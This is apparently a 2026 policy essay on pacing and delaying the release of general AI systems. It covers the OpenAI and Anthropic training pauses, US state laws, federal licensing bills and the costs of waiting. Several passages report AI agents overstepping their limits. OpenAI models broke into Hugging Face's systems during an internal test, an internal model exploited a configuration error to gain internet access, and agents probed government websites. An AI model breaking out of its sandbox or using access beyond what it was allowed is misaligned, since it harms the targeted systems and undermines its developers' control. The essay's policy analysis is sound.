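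He doubts the plan mainly because nobody keeps a lead. DeepMind thought it had one, then OpenAI did, and rivals caught up with both. By his own numbers, if racing shortens the time for research by twelve years (the change in the Metaculus forecast) and preserves a two-year lead, a year of late research has to be worth more than six years of early research. The researchers he spoke to said they already had more than enough to do with existing models.

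The second argument is that fast research now would use up the easy improvements in method, so later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and easy for others to notice. Without that research, an advanced AI might find the easy improvements itself and suddenly become far more capable. Epoch AI's figures count against this argument. Part of the fall in costs comes from cheaper chips, but a 13-fold drop every year suggests that researchers were still finding large improvements in method after several years of racing.

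The third argument is that a frightening but limited accident would make everyone take the danger seriously, and that it is better for this to happen five years before a catastrophe than five months before. Events in 2026 gave this some support. After AI agents broke into real systems that summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. It is unclear whether the alarm came early enough, because nobody knows how much time is left.

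### Models the public has not seen

Axios' *The AI twilight zone* says that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data from the training of future models months ahead. Hassabis estimated the gap between developers and the public at three to six months. If stronger models arrive every few months, people may still be forming an opinion of one system when its developer has moved on to the next.

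Withholding a model from customers also does not stop it from causing harm. During an internal test in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an internal OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

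Holding general systems back is meant to let the public first gain confidence in narrow ones. But news of a break-in by an unreleased model could damage people's trust in AI as much as a fault in a product they use. A rule that covered only releases would leave this risk in place, so a delay would also need rules for what happens inside the laboratory.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 on safety grounds. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release on August 7 because it had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules.

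OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring, which OpenAI estimated would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

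The pause had little effect on customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. According to 刘, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, though later releases would be affected.

Anthropic's position was less consistent. In June, it called for a global pause in AI development. In mid-August, it said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks.

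OpenAI's second pause came on September 25. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says the company paused hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behavior by its agents on government websites. Reuters attributes the pause to the research model's internet access. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. It resumed on October 1 but barred internet access while training its most advanced models.

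On September 29, in the middle of this second pause, OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, with GPT-6 Astra as its top model. The company was holding back the training of future systems while releasing one of its most autonomous products to the public. Premise 5 is about large-scale use, which neither of OpenAI's pauses did much to limit. Astra reached customers less than eight weeks after OpenAI slowed its release.

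The pauses still show that a company can stop when it has strong commercial reasons to continue. The August slowdown also had a threshold that OpenAI had written down beforehand, which many product launches lack. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume. Three weeks after training had restarted, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that examined OpenAI's internal systems, reported several new vulnerabilities.

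Outsiders also cannot easily tell why a company paused. Some of the online commenters 刘 describes worried that laboratories might cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly, and asked what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies.

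Altman seems to agree that individual pauses are not enough. He wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*).

### Who can refuse the next release

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, so to hold general systems back for years, someone else would need the power to block them. In the United States, state laws on the most advanced models do not give anyone that power. The table compares three of these laws with other kinds of rule, using The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the state laws.

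| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Nobody |
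| MONITOR Act, a federal bill | Get a license before releasing an advanced model | A new federal regulator |
| FDA approval of medical devices | Get authorization for a stated use before selling the device | The FDA |

The state laws can still help. Outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, and an incident report may warn other developers. Illinois's audits could show whether a company follows its own rules. But the penalties are small for the largest developers. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earned about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

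These laws differ from a license mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. SB 53 allows a developer that is unsure whether its model is safe to publish its framework and release the model anyway. A licensing law could keep that model off the market, which would give the developer a reason to produce better evidence. Medical-device approval also applies only to specific uses, so an authority that copied it would have to license a general model one use at a time.

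The White House has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order invited companies to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September, six companies signed an accord on audits and internal controls that left the companies to regulate themselves (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so a signatory could ignore an auditor's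 advice.

Yet the government did stop access to two general models that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals anywhere use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to both (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government allowed some US companies to use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On June 30, after a review of national security concerns, it lifted the restrictions (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

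This is the clearest evidence for premise 5, because a government held back leading general systems within days of deciding to. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and export limits control who may have a technology, so they are a poor way to check whether it works safely. Mythos 5's attack during the UK institute's test came only weeks after the review ended. The power to hold systems back is of limited use until officials know what to test for.

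Congress is considering more permanent powers. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

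Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three later proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which they say would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, which is close to what Alexander's criticism calls for.

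None of the three had become law by early December 2026. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, though the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. At Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of a given level of performance would fall about 47-fold in those 18 months.

### Whether institutions will wait anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor think that important institutions adopt new technology slowly, whether or not anyone orders them to. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Invention can happen quickly, but they expect the effects of AI on the economy to take decades. In their main historical example, factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign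 their buildings and the way people worked in them.

They see the same delay where AI could affect people's lives most. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these programs used decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are harder to check, and errors can go unnoticed in testing. For instance, Epic's tests did not reveal a flaw in its program for predicting sepsis: one of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

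If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, staging happens application by application, as each hospital or court decides for itself. Premise 5 would then not require a ban on general systems. Regulators would only have to keep enforcing the rules for devices, aircraft and similar products, while chatbots spread through less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions based on fear of superintelligence, and think such restrictions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies.

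The evidence on use partly supports them. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Pew's 2026 survey found that chatbots had become common at work, but it measured how many people used them, not for how many hours. According to Axios, the average manager still uses AI mostly as a search engine and to write better emails or presentations. Devices based on large language models were also slow to reach the FDA's list.

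Other data from 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. They expect slow adoption in medicine, but many people asked chatbots for medical advice without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Institutions are not always slow either. Many hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis programs before thorough independent tests, and Relins and Birks's call for a pause on general-purpose AI in policing suggests that police forces might not wait.

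Narayanan and Kapoor also write that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence against this, because OpenAI's models caused it during an internal test and slow adoption by hospitals would not have prevented it.

### What waiting would cost

While a general system is held back, people lose the benefits it would have brought. If it would have helped researchers find a treatment two years sooner, some patients will die who could have lived. Narrow systems reduce this loss when they can do the same work, as AlphaFold does for some drug research. The loss is therefore greatest for work that only general systems can do, and anyone who advocates holding back all general systems should be able to say what people would lose.

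The case for a delay depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a general system would save 10,000 lives a year, so that a two-year delay would lead to 20,000 deaths. If the worst plausible disaster would kill 10 million people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the worst plausible disaster would kill 100,000, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 20 points. People who agree on all the evidence about testing could still disagree about waiting because some take catastrophic risks more seriously than others.

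A delay can also increase the risk if it applies only to careful developers. Suppose a careful company's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and another year of testing would halve this to 1%. A less careful rival's system has a 10% chance. If the careful company waits, and there is a 20% chance that the rival takes its place during that year, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, compared with 2% without the delay. In this example, waiting increases the risk whenever the rival's chance of taking the careful company's place is above one in nine.

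By the same calculation, a common rule would be much more useful than a pause by one company. If every developer had to wait, the rival could not get ahead, and the risk would fall to 1%. Nolan reports that Anthropic has said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. A US licensing law could provide one for models released in the United States, but it would have much less power over a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.
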